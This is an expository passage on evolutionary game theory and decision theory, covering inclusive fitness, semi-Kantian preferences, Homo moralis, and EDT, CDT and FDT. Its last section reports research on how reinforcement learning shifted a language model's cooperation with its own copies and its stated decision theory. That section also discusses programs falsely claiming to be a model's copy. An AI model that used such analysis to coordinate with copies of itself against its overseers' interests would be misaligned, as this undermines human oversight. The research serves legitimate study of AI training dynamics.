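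The ambiguity might arise because neighbour-modulated fitness does not distinguish a benefit that a helper's behaviour causes from one that merely accompanies it. Among full siblings in the helping game, a helper loses 1 by helping and receives 1 more than a non-helper does, on average. It receives the extra help because both siblings inherited the same gene, and would still receive it if it stopped helping. Now suppose that a helper among strangers also loses 1 and receives 1 more on average, but because its help prompts some partners to help in return. This helper would lose the extra help if it stopped. Neighbour-modulated fitness correctly gives −1 + 1 = 0 in both cases.

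Inclusive fitness separates these. For the siblings, −1 is the effect of helping on the helper, and the other 1 is an effect of 2 on the sibling, weighted by r. For the strangers, the prompted help is an effect of the helper on itself, so a biologist would subtract it from the cost. This supports Martens. But although inclusive fitness makes the causal assumptions explicit, a biologist still has to know why partners help before calculating it.

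The parallel with CDT is incomplete in another way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, for a causal theorist, the probabilities in an expected value may depend on the act only through what the act causes. Inclusive fitness meets this condition for the effects b and c, but relatedness is not an effect of anything the helper does. It is the same difference between two conditional proportions that appears in Jeffrey's formula. The correlation enters the evidential accounting through the probabilities and the inclusive accounting through the values, as a degree of concern for the partner.

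A selfish CDT agent who faces her copy therefore can't appeal to inclusive fitness as a reason to help, because it would support helping only if she already valued the copy's payoff. Since the two accountings predict the same changes in a population when both apply, no measurement of those changes could show whether selection is "really" causal or evidential.

### Whether the formula supports evidential decision theory

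Skyrms held that correlation calls for one theory in evolution and another in rational choice, and he did not take his result as an argument for EDT. In his 1990 essay he wrote that Savage's theory gives the right answers in cases like Newcomb's problem, provided that its states are outside the agent's influence. Four years later he showed that Jeffrey's formula gives the right fitness. These positions are consistent. The formula gives the average number of offspring that a type in a population leaves, or the average result that an agent should expect on learning that she has done something, but it is a further claim that the agent ought to choose by that average.

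The gap is easier to see in an example without partners. Suppose a gene makes insects bask in the sun, which overheats them and reduces their offspring by 0.2. The gene happens to be tightly linked to one for disease resistance, which adds 0.5 offspring. If every basker is resistant and no other insect is, baskers leave 2.3 offspring and the others leave 2. Basking spreads, as Jeffrey's formula correctly predicts, even though basking itself only does harm. A resistant insect that stayed in the shade would leave 2.5 offspring, and once recombination produces such insects, they will replace the baskers, much as false beards replace true ones.

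The spread of basking does not show that an insect has good reason to bask. A defender of EDT might answer that an agent who already knew whether she was resistant would learn nothing from her own basking, so EDT would not imply that she should bask either. That may be right, but it defends EDT as a theory of choice and does not rely on the baskers' success.

The formula might instead support EDT because agents who follow it do well. Players who cooperate with their copies end up with more, just as those who take one box in Newcomb's problem end up richer. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, takes this kind of argument seriously but concludes that evidential agents' expected wealth does not vindicate their theory, because their success does not generalise. Success under selection generalises no better, since cooperators prosper at some levels of assortment and disappear at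 others. Those who prosper also need not be following any theory.

*How evolutionary biology challenges the classical theory of rational choice* considers the opposite view. In some evolutionary models, the fittest behaviour breaks the rules of standard decision theory. For example, an organism may do best by betting on an event it knows to be less probable. One interpretation is that the standard theory of rationality is wrong, or at least incomplete. Applying this to the twin prisoner's dilemma requires the premise that whatever selection favours is rational. A causal theorist has no reason to grant that premise, and the basking insects are a reason to doubt it.

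Human behaviour doesn't settle the question either. People often cooperate in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas in the laboratory, and Skyrms suggested that correlated encounters among our ancestors could explain this tendency. Barrett, Eells and colleagues (1999), in *Models and Reality*, suggest instead that people may confuse correlation with cause, telling themselves that the other player is just like them and will do whatever they do. An evidential theorist wouldn't consider that reasoning confused, as long as the other player really is similar enough.

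Barrett and colleagues also doubt that the model fits human history. Our ancestors lived in small bands, where people who met once would usually meet again, so true one-shot dilemmas must have been rare. It is also unclear whether parents pass the disposition to cooperate to their children, by genes or by learning, as the model requires. Since people in the experiments behave differently from one another, researchers should at least be able to test whether parents pass it on today.

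## Which preferences and decision rules selection favours

Biologists use imaginary rational choosers to predict what will evolve, but many real animals also make choices, and they inherit some of the preferences and habits of reasoning behind those choices. If offspring choose the way their parents do, and payoffs determine how many offspring each individual leaves, selection can change what individuals want or how they reason. Either change might lead them to help their copies.

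### Altruistic and semi-Kantian preferences

An agent who reasons causally treats her partner's act as fixed. Let F(x, y) be the payoff for doing x when the partner does y. If she wants only this payoff, she defects in the helping game, whoever her partner is. Two other preferences could make her help:

- Altruistic: F(x, y) + r × F(y, x), her own payoff plus r times her partner's.
- Semi-Kantian: r × F(x, x) + (1 − r) × F(x, y), which gives weight r to the payoff she would get if her partner acted as she does, and the remaining weight to her payoff given what he in fact does.

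The altruistic preference turns Hamilton's 1971 test into a motive. Bergstrom (1993), in *On the Evolution of Altruistic Ethical Rules for Siblings*, sums it up for siblings as "Love thy sibling half as well as thyself". The other formula comes from Grafen's 1979 paper. Bergstrom called it semi-Kantian, after Immanuel Kant, who held that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. A semi-Kantian agent cares about what would happen if her partner copied her, whether or not she believes he will.

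Okasha and Martens compared the two preferences by looking for Nash equilibria, pairs of acts in which each is a best reply to the other. In the helping game with r = 3/4, the values to the agent are:

| | Altruistic, partner helps | Altruistic, partner defects | Semi-Kantian, partner helps | Semi-Kantian, partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent helps | 1.75 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Agent defects | 1.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

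Helping is better by 0.5 in every column, so both agents help. When the partner helps, the altruist's values are 0.75 higher than the semi-Kantian's, but they are higher for both her acts, so her choice is unaffected. For any r, the advantage of helping is rb − c under either preference, so both agents help exactly when selection favours helping.

This agreement depends on the payoffs being additive. Suppose two helpers who meet each get the earlier bonus of 0.8, and r is 0.4. Rare helpers then average 0.4 × 1.8 + 0.6 × (−1) = 0.12 while defectors get 0, so helping spreads from any starting point. An altruist whose partner defects values helping at −1 + 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so she defects too. A semi-Kantian in the same position helps, because she values helping at 0.12.

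*Ethics, Evolution, and Games Among Family and Neighbors* (Bergstrom, 2009) explains why the semi-Kantian's value equals the rare helpers' average. Suppose nearly everyone does y and a few mutants do x. A mutant's partner is another mutant with probability r and otherwise does y, so mutants average r × F(x, x) + (1 − r) × F(x, y). This is also the semi-Kantian value of doing x against a partner who does y. The mutants can't invade if it is lower than F(y, y), the payoff everyone else gets. A population can therefore resist every mutant only if its members already do what semi-Kantian agents would do in their place.

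### A stag hunt between clones

The difference between the preferences is easiest to see between clones, where r is 1 and altruists care about their partners as much as they do about themselves. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, but either may leave to chase a hare. Suppose a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3, and a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets nothing.

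| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff: stag | 4 | 0 |
| Own payoff: hare | 3 | 3 |
| Full altruist's value: stag | 8 | 3 |
| Full altruist's value: hare | 3 | 6 |
| Full Kantian's value: stag | 4 | 4 |
| Full Kantian's value: hare | 3 | 3 |

Two altruists who expect each other to hunt hares will both do so, since if one switched to the stag, their combined payoff would fall from 6 to 3. Kantians hunt the stag whatever they expect the other to do. Selection among clones favours hunting the stag, because clones meet only their own type and stag hunters leave more offspring than hare hunters. A population of full altruists could therefore keep hunting hares until a mutant lineage of stag hunters replaced it.

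Bergstrom used a similar game between siblings. If a shared stag is worth more than twice as much as a hare, rare stag hunters can invade a population of hare hunters, because half of them have a sibling who also hunts stags. Siblings who care half as much about each other as about themselves can still get stuck hunting hares.

Bergstrom also proved a more general result for games where the total payoff is higher when partners act alike than when they act differently. In these games, every act that can persist among semi-Kantians can also persist among altruists, but altruists may get stuck in other patterns too. When acting differently gives the higher total, the relationship reverses, and altruists have fewer stable patterns than semi-Kantians. The totals are equal in the original helping game, so the two preferences agree there.

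### Clones that randomise

In Skyrms's clone game, two partners earn the most in total when one defects and the other cooperates. A defector earns 7 against a cooperator and 2 against another defector, while a cooperator earns 3 against another cooperator and 1 against a defector. Hamilton's test predicts a stable mixture of cooperation and defection in this game, a result Skyrms called "surely wrong".

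He was right about clones that always do one or the other. But suppose that a clone can inherit a tendency to cooperate with probability q, and that two clones with the same q decide independently. Their average payoff is

3q² + (1 + 7)q(1 − q) + 2(1 − q)² = 2 + 4q − 3q².

This is highest when q is 2/3, where it equals 10/3. Clones that cooperate two-thirds of the time therefore replace both pure cooperators and pure defectors. They do better because in four pairs out of nine, one partner cooperates and the other defects, and such a pair earns a total of 8, compared with 6 for two cooperators.

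Hamilton's test gives the same answer. If a full altruist's partner cooperates with probability q, cooperating is worth 6q + 8(1 − q) to her and defecting is worth 8q + 4(1 − q). The two are equal when q is 2/3. So the test gives the wrong answer for a population of two pure types but the right one for clones that randomise. Bergstrom recounts that Grafen found something similar in another game in 1979, and wrote that the inclusive fitness approach "amazingly happens to give the correct answer".

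This happens because a small change in q has the same effect on both preferences when the partners start with the same q. That only shows where the curve is flat, which could be a peak or a trough. In the stag hunt, altruistic clones are indifferent between the two acts if each hunts the stag with probability 3/8, but sharing that probability gives them their lowest possible average payoff, 2.44, which is less than they would get from always chasing hares.

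Clones could do even better in the clone game if some difference distinguished them. Suppose that one of them hatches first and that both inherit the rule "cooperate if older, defect if younger". Every pair then gets a total of 8, an average of 4 per clone.

Roles like these also affect which preference selection favours in species that reproduce sexually. Bergstrom considered siblings whose behaviour depends on whether they are older or younger. Selection favours the semi-Kantian preference if one gene controls behaviour in both roles, and the altruistic preference if separate, unlinked genes control them.

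The stag hunt illustrates why. A shared stag is worth 8 to each sibling, a hare is worth 3, and everyone starts by chasing hares. A mutation that makes its carriers hunt stags in both roles can spread, because half of them have a sibling with the same mutation, which gives carriers an average of 8/2 = 4. A mutation that affects only older siblings can't spread, because each carrier waits for a younger sibling who is chasing a hare. The population then keeps chasing hares, as a population of altruists might also have done.

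Recessive mutations, which affect only individuals with two copies, follow another formula. Among siblings, the formula gives weight 1/5 to the payoff if both do the new act, 3/5 to the payoff for doing it alone, and 1/5 to the payoff of a sibling who doesn't do it. The preference that selection favours can therefore depend on details of inheritance that have no counterpart in the twin prisoner's dilemma.

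### *Homo moralis*

These comparisons involve only two preferences. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, asked which preference would survive if mutations could produce almost any other. Their theorem, which appeared in a journal in 2013, uses the following model:

- Individuals from a large population meet in pairs and play a symmetric game.
- Each individual has a utility function, which can be any continuous function of the two players' strategies, and maximises it. Reproduction depends only on the payoffs of the game.
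- Players know how common each preference is among the partners they might meet, but not which one their partner has.
- Matching can be assortative, but players have no control over it. The index of assortativity is the value of r for a very rare mutant.

*Homo moralis* is a person with a semi-Kantian preference. The weight on the Kantian part is the person's degree of morality, which is 0 for the selfish *homo oeconomicus* and 1 for a full Kantian. By the theorem, selection favours a degree of morality equal to the index of assortativity.

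Suppose, for example, that two siblings contribute to a common project. If one contributes x and the other y, each receives x + y, and contributing x costs x²/2. A person with degree of morality κ contributes 1 + κ, so a selfish sibling contributes 1, a full Kantian 2, and someone halfway between them 1.5. Among siblings, r is 1/2, and the average payoffs are:

| Nearly everyone contributes | Their payoff | Rare mutants who contribute 1 | Rare mutants who contribute 1.5 | Rare mutants who contribute 2 |
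|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | – | 1.625 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.875 | 1.75 | – | 1.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.125 | – |

Only the population that contributes 1.5 does better than both kinds of mutant. Full Kantians earn more when everyone is like them, but siblings who are less moral can invade. A rare mutant in the middle row does best by also contributing 1.5, so it has no advantage over the others.

The exact theorem has two parts. First, the preference with the right degree of morality is stable against every mutant that behaves differently, provided that its holders have a single best reply to each strategy they play among themselves. Second, a preference is unstable if its holders would settle on a single strategy that holders of the first preference would not play among themselves, provided that for every strategy there is a possible mutant that always plays it.

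Selfish preferences can survive if matching is random or if nobody's payoff depends on anyone else. Otherwise, assortative matching usually undermines them. Matching can be assortative through learning as well as genes. If each child copies a parent 80% of the time and a random adult the rest of the time, the index of assortativity for siblings is 0.8²/2 = 0.32. The index can also differ between activities, so Alger and Weibull expect the same person to be moral with family and selfish in a large market.

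The assumption that preferences are hidden matters because people may treat someone differently if they can see her preferences. For example, someone known to resent unfair offers may receive better ones, so selection can favour resentment even when matching is random. Visible preferences can also act as markers, which can be faked just as green beards can.

Later work changed other assumptions. In 2016, Alger and Weibull extended the result from pairs to larger groups. In 2017, the economist Jonathan Newton showed that the result no longer holds if assortativity can evolve along with preferences. In 2020, Alger, Weibull and the biologist Laurent Lehmann studied groups connected by limited migration, where neighbours also compete. The stable preferences in that setting can include an attitude, possibly spiteful, towards the neighbours' payoffs.

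*Homo moralis* can also violate the axioms of standard expected utility theory, under which a gamble can't be better than the best act it might select. A full Kantian in the clone game would rather cooperate with probability 2/3 than choose either act for certain. Alger and Weibull accept the violation and point out that their agents still maximise a well-defined function.

### The argument for evidential decision theory

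Nothing so far required a new decision rule, because every agent reasoned causally and only her preferences changed. But a selfish agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) also helps a close enough copy. One could argue that selection favours her rule as follows:

1. Selection increases the types with the highest average fitness.
2. A type's average fitness is its conditional expected value, as Skyrms showed.
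3. An EDT agent chooses the act with the highest conditional expected value.
4. If she wants as many offspring as possible and her probabilities match the real pairing proportions, she therefore does what the fittest type does.
5. Agents who follow EDT therefore leave more offspring than agents who follow other rules.
6. Selection therefore favours EDT.

The first premise holds in the simple models, where types breed true and nothing else affects their numbers. The second is an identity, and the third is a definition.

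The fourth step is harder to satisfy than it looks. If everyone in a population helps, an agent can't count how often a defector's partner helps and would have to estimate it from rare mutants or mistakes. Her probabilities will also differ from the pairing proportions if she knows something about herself that most members of her type don't.

The fifth step doesn't follow. Agents who follow EDT leave more offspring than those who act differently, but not than those who do the same things for other reasons. Suppose that a selfish EDT agent thinks her partner will copy her with probability r, and will otherwise help with probability p. In the helping game she values her acts as follows:

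- Helping: r + (1 − r)(2p − 1)
- Defecting: (1 − r) × 2p

A causal agent with a semi-Kantian preference, who thinks her partner will help with probability p, gives each act the same value as the other agent does. The r in these formulas can be a belief about the partner or a weight in the agent's preferences. The two agents would also agree in any other symmetric two-player game with simultaneous choices, so selection in such games can't favour one over the other.

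An argument of the same form could support causal decision theory (CDT). When payoffs are additive, a CDT agent who wants to maximise her inclusive fitness also does what selection favours, so selection would seem to favour CDT. The two arguments have opposite conclusions about the same population, so neither can reliably identify a decision rule.

### Different minds, same behaviour

The general objection is that selection acts on what animals do, and many kinds of mind can produce the same behaviour. A parent who gives up food for a child may value the child's life. She may instead be entirely selfish but follow a rule under which she cares for her children because her own parent followed that rule. Or she might feed whatever is in the nest without any reasoning. All three parents leave the same number of offspring if they feed the same children.

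Bergstrom wrote that in a constant environment no observation could show whether selection had shaped preferences or hard-wired acts, but that a changing environment favours individuals who can choose. Suppose that full siblings help each other at a cost of 1 when the help is worth 3 to the recipient, and that its value then falls to 1.5. Siblings with a fixed habit keep helping at a loss, because the benefit multiplied by their relatedness of 1/2 is only 0.75. Siblings with either of the two preferences stop as soon as they notice the change.

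More varied situations can also separate preferences from decision rules. Suppose that two clones play the helping game one after the other, and the second sees the first one's move. If the first has helped, a selfish EDT agent moving second already knows it, so she learns nothing new about her copy from her own act. She defects and gets 2 instead of 1. The first player can foresee this and also defects, so both get 0.

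When the players move in turn, two clones who care about each other as much as themselves both help, since the second player prefers a total payoff of 2 to a total of 1. They get 1 each and leave more offspring than the selfish pair, so selection favours the causal altruists over the selfish evidential reasoners. An evidential reasoner could avoid the problem by committing before she knows what her partner has done, but then she is choosing a policy, not a single act.

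### A gene with two effects

EDT also has trouble when a gene causes both an act and an unrelated harm. Suppose that a gene makes caterpillars eat a certain leaf and separately gives them a weak gut. The leaf adds 0.1 offspring and the weak gut takes away 0.5. With a baseline of 2, the possible combinations are:

| | Strong gut | Weak gut |
|---|---|---|
| Eats the leaf | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Avoids the leaf | 2.0 | 1.5 |

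At first, only caterpillars with the gene eat the leaf, so eaters produce 1.6 offspring and the others produce 2. An EDT agent who didn't know whether she had the gene would avoid the leaf, because eating it would be evidence that she had a weak gut. But a mutant that carries the gene and avoids the leaf still has a weak gut, and produces only 1.5 offspring. A strong-gutted mutant that eats the leaf produces 2.1, and its descendants take over.

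Selection thus judges the rule about eating by what happens when a mutation changes that rule and nothing else. The same is true of clones in the helping game, but there the mutation eventually changes the partner's behaviour too. If a defector arises among helpers, she leaves 4 offspring because her sister still helps her, while an ordinary helper leaves 3. After that, her descendants pair only with each other and leave 2 each:

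| Generation | Descendants of one defector | Descendants of one helper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | 16 | 27 |

The first defector gains from a single act of defection, as a causal theorist would expect, but her lineage loses by following a rule of defecting. Some people conclude that selection favours a policy-level theory, such as functional decision theory (FDT), which evaluates a whole rule for choosing instead of one act at a time. An FDT agent helps her clone because they share a decision procedure, and she eats the leaf because the gene's effect on her gut doesn't depend on that procedure.

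The table below compares four kinds of agent. The first three columns cover games between clones. In the sequential game, the second player has seen the first player help.

| Agent | Helping game, at once | Helping game, second player | Stag hunt, expecting hare | Leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, follows EDT | Helps | Defects | Stag | Avoids |
| Selfish, follows FDT | Helps | Helps | Stag | Eats |
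| Altruistic, follows CDT | Helps | Helps | Hare | Eats |
| Kantian, follows CDT | Helps | Helps | Stag | Eats |
| What selection favours | Helps | Helps | Stag | Eats |

In the stag hunt column, the agents expect hare hunting because it is the established practice, but the EDT agent is still certain that her clone will match her. In the last column, the defence of EDT from the basking insects case applies again, since an agent who already knew about her gene would eat the leaf. But in the sequential game, knowing more leads her to defect.

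Retaliation may also support policy-level theories. An animal gains nothing from a costly fight with a thief that has already taken its food, yet others may avoid robbing animals that are known to fight back. Selection can then favour a disposition to retaliate even when a particular act of retaliation is a pure loss. But anger would produce the same behaviour in an animal with no theory of choice, and sometimes so would concern for how fighting back affects its reputation.

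The table doesn't single out FDT either, since a causal agent with Kantian preferences makes all the same choices. The two can choose differently when partners share a decision procedure but aren't related. Imagine two species that have independently evolved the same procedure, and suppose every individual plays the helping game with a member of the other species. An FDT agent helps because her partner runs the same procedure. But a mutant that defects gets 2 instead of 1, and so do its descendants, because their partners come from the other species and haven't inherited the mutation. Defection spreads in both species until everyone gets 0. A causal agent whose Kantian weight equals relatedness, which is zero here, would have defected from the start.

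Two siblings may share a gene for helping but think so differently that functional decision theory (FDT) gives neither a reason to help the other. Selection still favours helping if rb > c. For selection, a copy is an individual that would inherit the same change in behaviour, whether or not it thinks the same way.

A defender of FDT could accept both examples. The two species were better off when everyone helped, and their members had good reason to keep helping as long as their procedures matched. On this view, the spread of defection shows only that selection can replace agents who choose well with agents who end up worse off. That is a reasonable defence of FDT as a theory of rational choice, but a defender who uses it must give up the claim that selection favours FDT.

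## Selection of decision dispositions in AI systems

Developers copy AI models, compare them and train them by reward, so a process like natural selection can change how a model treats its copies. The direction of the change depends on what varies, what carries over to the next round, and what competes with what. These differ between three processes:

| Process | What varies | What carries over | What competes |
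|---|---|---|---|
| Competition between models for use | Whole models and the recipes for training them | Weights, which developers can copy exactly, and recipes, which they reuse with changes | Models from one or several developers |
| Evolutionary simulation | Types of agent | The type, which offspring inherit | All the agents in the population |
| Reinforcement learning | The outputs one model gives to a prompt | A change in the model that makes higher-scoring outputs more likely | Often only outputs for the same prompt |

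The first process resembles competition between clones. A developer can run thousands of identical copies of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this competition using population genetics. Each training recipe has a share of the population, an expected fitness and a heritable trait, and fitter recipes supply more of the next generation. The trait could be a tendency to cooperate with copies. This tendency would be an advantage only if it won a model more users, for example because customers made many copies work together. But recipes differ in many ways at once, so a recipe that succeeded for other reasons could also spread the tendency.

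In reinforcement learning, the population consists of one model's possible outputs. A model that cooperates in 75% of its outputs is like a population in which 75% of members cooperate, and training changes this percentage by making some outputs more likely and others less likely.

### Decision theories in a simulated population

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) simulated a contest between decision theories. Pairs of agents played a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators got 7 each, two defectors got 4 each, and a lone defector got 10 while its partner got 1. These are the payoffs of the helping game multiplied by 3, with 4 added to each.

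The population began with equal numbers of defectors, unconditional cooperators and agents that follow functional decision theory (FDT). The defectors represented agents that follow causal decision theory (CDT), since such agents always defect in this game. Topper left out evidential decision theory (EDT) because of its problems and unpopularity.

Before each game, both agents received a signal of their partner's type, which was right 90% of the time. The FDT agents assumed that another FDT agent with the same signal would make the same choice. They calculated that they should cooperate if the signal indicated an FDT agent and defect otherwise. The average payoffs in the first generation were:

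| Partner | FDT agent gets | Defector gets | Cooperator gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | 3.85 | 4 | 1 |
| Cooperator | 9.85 | 10 | 7 |
| FDT agent | 6.70 | 4.30 | 1.30 |
| Average | 6.8 | 6.1 | 3.1 |

Topper then ran the simulation with 10,000 agents and 100 rounds of games per generation. In each generation, 1% of the agents reproduced and 1% died, with high scorers more likely to reproduce and low scorers more likely to die. Another 0.1% changed to a random type. FDT agents came to dominate the population, even when the signal was only about 65% accurate. At 60% accuracy or less, they always defected and did no better or worse than the CDT agents.

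The simulation's design determined much of this result. The FDT agents were in effect green beards, but the simulation included no impostors that gave off the FDT signal just as reliably and always defected. Among FDT agents, an impostor would average 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, while FDT agents average 6.7 with each other. Impostors would therefore spread until they made up about 44% of the population, at which point FDT agents who knew the proportions would stop cooperating.

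Topper also started some runs with a large majority of CDT agents. FDT agents still took over, but only if there was mutation. Without it, CDT agents continued to outnumber them by about nine to one. Topper observed that FDT agents began cooperating with each other only when the two groups were about equal. Mutation turned agents into random types, which steadily moved the population towards equal numbers. In these runs, mutation apparently made FDT agents common enough for selection to favour them.

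In a second game, each agent faced a predictor and two transparent boxes. One box held 1,000, and the other held 10,000 only if the predictor expected the agent to leave the first box untouched on seeing both full. With a predictor that was right 99% of the time, FDT agents averaged 9,910 and CDT agents 1,100, so FDT agents quickly took over. It would have been useful to include EDT here, because an EDT agent would probably have behaved like an FDT agent in the prisoner's dilemma, but it takes both boxes when it sees that they are full, as a CDT agent does.

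In the third game, every agent guessed a number from 0 to 100 and tried to get as close as possible to two-thirds of the average guess. Some agents guessed at random. In the first round, CDT agents guessed 23.68 and FDT agents guessed 21.05, which was correct. The CDT agents were wrong because Topper had programmed them to ignore other CDT agents when estimating the average. CDT does not require this, since an agent can predict what others like it will do without believing it influences them. If the CDT agents had predicted everyone correctly, both types would have guessed 20 and done equally well. Topper acknowledges that this version of CDT was "perhaps rather shallow".

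In all three games, selection acted on behaviour that Topper had assigned to each theory. In the first game, a simple rule such as "cooperate if the signal is FDT" would have spread just as well, even if the agents following it used no decision theory.

### Training Kimi K2.6 against its copies

The experiment in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* started with a language model that could already reason about decision theory. The experimenters wrote 32 prompts, each describing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against another instance of the model with the same weights and prompt. Half of the prompts used the payoffs of the helping game. In the other half, a lone defector earned 10 instead of 2.

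Some prompts were stories, such as one about two boats that could limit their catch or strip a lake of fish. Others hid the choice in an unrelated task, such as writing a haiku, where mentioning a river counted as cooperating. None of the prompts contained words like "prisoner" or "defect", but Kimi reliably recognised the situation.

Each training step had four parts:

1. Kimi produced 16 outputs for each prompt.
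2. The experimenters scored each output by the average number of points its choice would earn against the other 15.
3. They subtracted the average score of the 16.
4. They adjusted the model to make outputs with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

After 70 steps, or about 36,000 outputs, the model's behavior had settled. The experimenters published sample outputs for a prompt in which two market vendors could hold their prices or slash them. At steps 1 and 35, the model argued that an identical copy would make the same choice, so it should hold its prices. At step 70, it argued that slashing was better whatever the other vendor did. It still mentioned that the other vendor was a copy, but as a reason to expect the copy to slash prices too.

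The experimenters then asked Kimi 1,000 times which decision theory was correct. It named CDT 3.4 times as often as before training, when it had mostly preferred FDT and related theories to EDT.

They also used 130 questions from a benchmark on attitudes to decision theory, and classified each answer as agreeing with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither. Twenty-four answers moved from EDT only to CDT only, and two moved the other way. Only three of the 24 concerned prisoner's dilemmas against copies, so the change extended well beyond the training problems. Of the others, seven involved a predictor, eight involved several parties, three were about stag hunts and three were abstract.

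The result also depended on how the experimenters phrased the question. Most users of the internet forum LessWrong favour taking one box in Newcomb's problem, as evidential decision theory and functional decision theory both recommend.

| Question | Answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma? | Yes | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
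| Does LessWrong recommend irrational behaviour in the twin prisoner's dilemma? | Yes | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Given that most LessWrong users take one box, do you agree more with EDT or CDT? | CDT | 11.8% | 25.4% |

The first two rows are hard to reconcile if training gave the model a single consistent view. When a question mentioned LessWrong, the model's reasoning tended to lead it to agree that cooperation was rational. One commenter on the post objected that a model can play many characters with different views, and that its answers may reflect what it expects the user to want. Training clearly changed the answers, but we can't conclude that Kimi now has a settled belief in CDT.

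The experimenters claim only to have shown that such an effect is possible. They used a very simple environment and a design chosen to make the effect easy to observe. They consider it very unlikely that developers would train commercial models on problems so similar to the twin prisoner's dilemma. More general training with several agents might produce a weaker and noisier effect, although models could receive much more of that training. Developers might also be able to override the effect easily by training for the attitudes they want. The experimenters had no good estimate of how large the effect would be in practice.

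The experiment provides little evidence about whether models can recognise their copies, because every prompt stated that the partner was one. No training prompt used a stranger for comparison, so it is also unclear how much this statement affected the model's choices, although the sample outputs show that the model used it in its reasoning. Outside an experiment, such a statement could be false, and a program that falsely claimed to be a copy would be a false beard.

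### Why the scoring favoured defection

Each group of 16 outputs is a closed group, in which relatedness is −1/(n − 1). For 16 outputs it is −1/15. With the payoffs of the helping game, a cooperating output therefore scores 1 + 2/15 = 17/15 less than a defecting one. The scores below are a calculation from the published scoring rule, not measurements from the experiment:

| Outputs that cooperate | Cooperator's score | Defector's score | Group average | Cooperator's reward | Defector's reward |
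|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | 0 | – |
| 12 | 0.47 | 1.60 | 0.75 | −0.28 | +0.85 |
| 4 | −0.60 | 0.53 | 0.25 | −0.85 | +0.28 |
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

In every mixed group, defecting earns 17/15, or about 1.13, more than cooperating. In the prompts where a lone defector earned 10, the difference rises from 1.67 when one output cooperates to 9.13 when 15 do, so the pressure to defect is strongest when cooperation is common.

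All 16 outputs come from the same model, but that doesn't give cooperators an advantage, because they still meet cooperators slightly less often than defectors do.

The first and last rows show that a group in which everyone cooperates earns 1 point per output and a group in which everyone defects earns nothing, but both get a reward of zero. Training therefore does nothing to preserve cooperation for its own sake, and Kimi's average score fell as training went on. One commenter thought this meant the training method was broken, but the experimenters replied that it improves a model's score against fixed opponents. The final model would do better than the original against the same partner, but each successive model does worse against its own copies as defection spreads.

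The result would have been different if the experimenters had compared whole models, each playing only its own copies. In the helping game, a model that always cooperates would score 1 and a model that always defects would score 0. These scores are also calculated from the published set-up, because the experiment did not include this comparison. The same game can therefore favour defection among the outputs of each model and cooperation among the models. Biologists would call the first selection within groups and the second selection between groups.

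The prompts with a payoff of 10 complicate the comparison. If a model cooperates with probability q and its copies choose independently, its average score is

q² + (10 − 1) × q(1 − q) = 9q − 8q².

This reaches its maximum of 2.53 when q is 9/16. Comparing whole models on these prompts would therefore favour one that cooperated a little over half the time, because a lone defector gains much more than its partner loses. Always cooperating would still be better than always defecting.

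### Does defecting mean following CDT?

The scoring rewarded defection, whatever reasoning led to it. An EDT agent might also have defected in Kimi's position. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* explains in a footnote that whether it would depends on how sure the model is of its own tendencies.

Suppose Kimi and its copy play a prisoner's dilemma, and each independently cooperates with probability q. If Kimi follows evidential decision theory (EDT) and knows q, it defects, because its own choice is no evidence about its copy's. If it knows only that q is either 0 or 1, it cooperates, because its copy must then make the same choice.

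Between these extremes, Kimi's own choice is evidence about q. If Kimi initially considers every value of q equally likely, then after cooperating it should expect its copy to cooperate with probability 2/3. That is below the 75% an EDT agent needs in the helping game, so an EDT agent with this prior defects. The Jeffreys prior, another common starting assumption, gives more weight to values near 0 and 1. It makes the probability exactly 75%, which leaves an EDT agent indifferent.

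A model trained to defect could thus have concluded that EDT was correct and that it knew its own habits well. Kimi moved towards CDT instead, perhaps because CDT offers the simplest and most familiar argument for defecting. A commenter pointed out that Kimi's training data probably also links CDT with defecting in prisoner's dilemmas more generally. The scoring in this experiment therefore explains Kimi's behaviour, but the change in its stated theory also depends on what it had learned before.

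### When cooperation could survive the scoring

If Kimi had always cooperated, every output would have received a reward of zero, and training would have had nothing to reinforce. The experimenters suggest that a developer could use this fact by first teaching the model to choose the policy it would want all of its copies to follow, and then to carry it out. In the helping game, that policy is to always cooperate.

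Occasional mistakes can undo the protection. If the model defects by mistake 1% of the time, about 15% of groups will contain at least one defector. A lone defector scores 2 against a group average of 0.94, so training reinforces its mistake. A rare false beard among true ones has the same advantage, and here there is no penalty for defecting to offset it.

If the payoffs were changed so that a lone defector earned 4, the best policy for all the copies would be to cooperate 75% of the time. Some outputs that followed this policy correctly would therefore defect, and training would reinforce them. To avoid this, the experimenters suggest giving the model a random number from an outside source to base its choice on, so that it would not have to learn to randomise by itself.

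Alternatively, developers could reward each output with the total points of both players. In the helping game, cooperating always adds 1 to the total. Within a group of 16, cooperators would then score 14/15 more than defectors. The experimenters think developers probably use a shared reward like this when they train several copies to work on one task. If so, ordinary training for teamwork might make models more likely to cooperate, and perhaps less likely to follow CDT, though the experiment did not test this.

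### Learning from what has worked

Kimi's training scored outputs against each other within small groups, but the pressure towards defection does not depend on that. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied agents that estimate the value of each action from its past rewards. They proved that these agents can settle only on a ratifiable policy, one that still looks best after the agent has settled on it.

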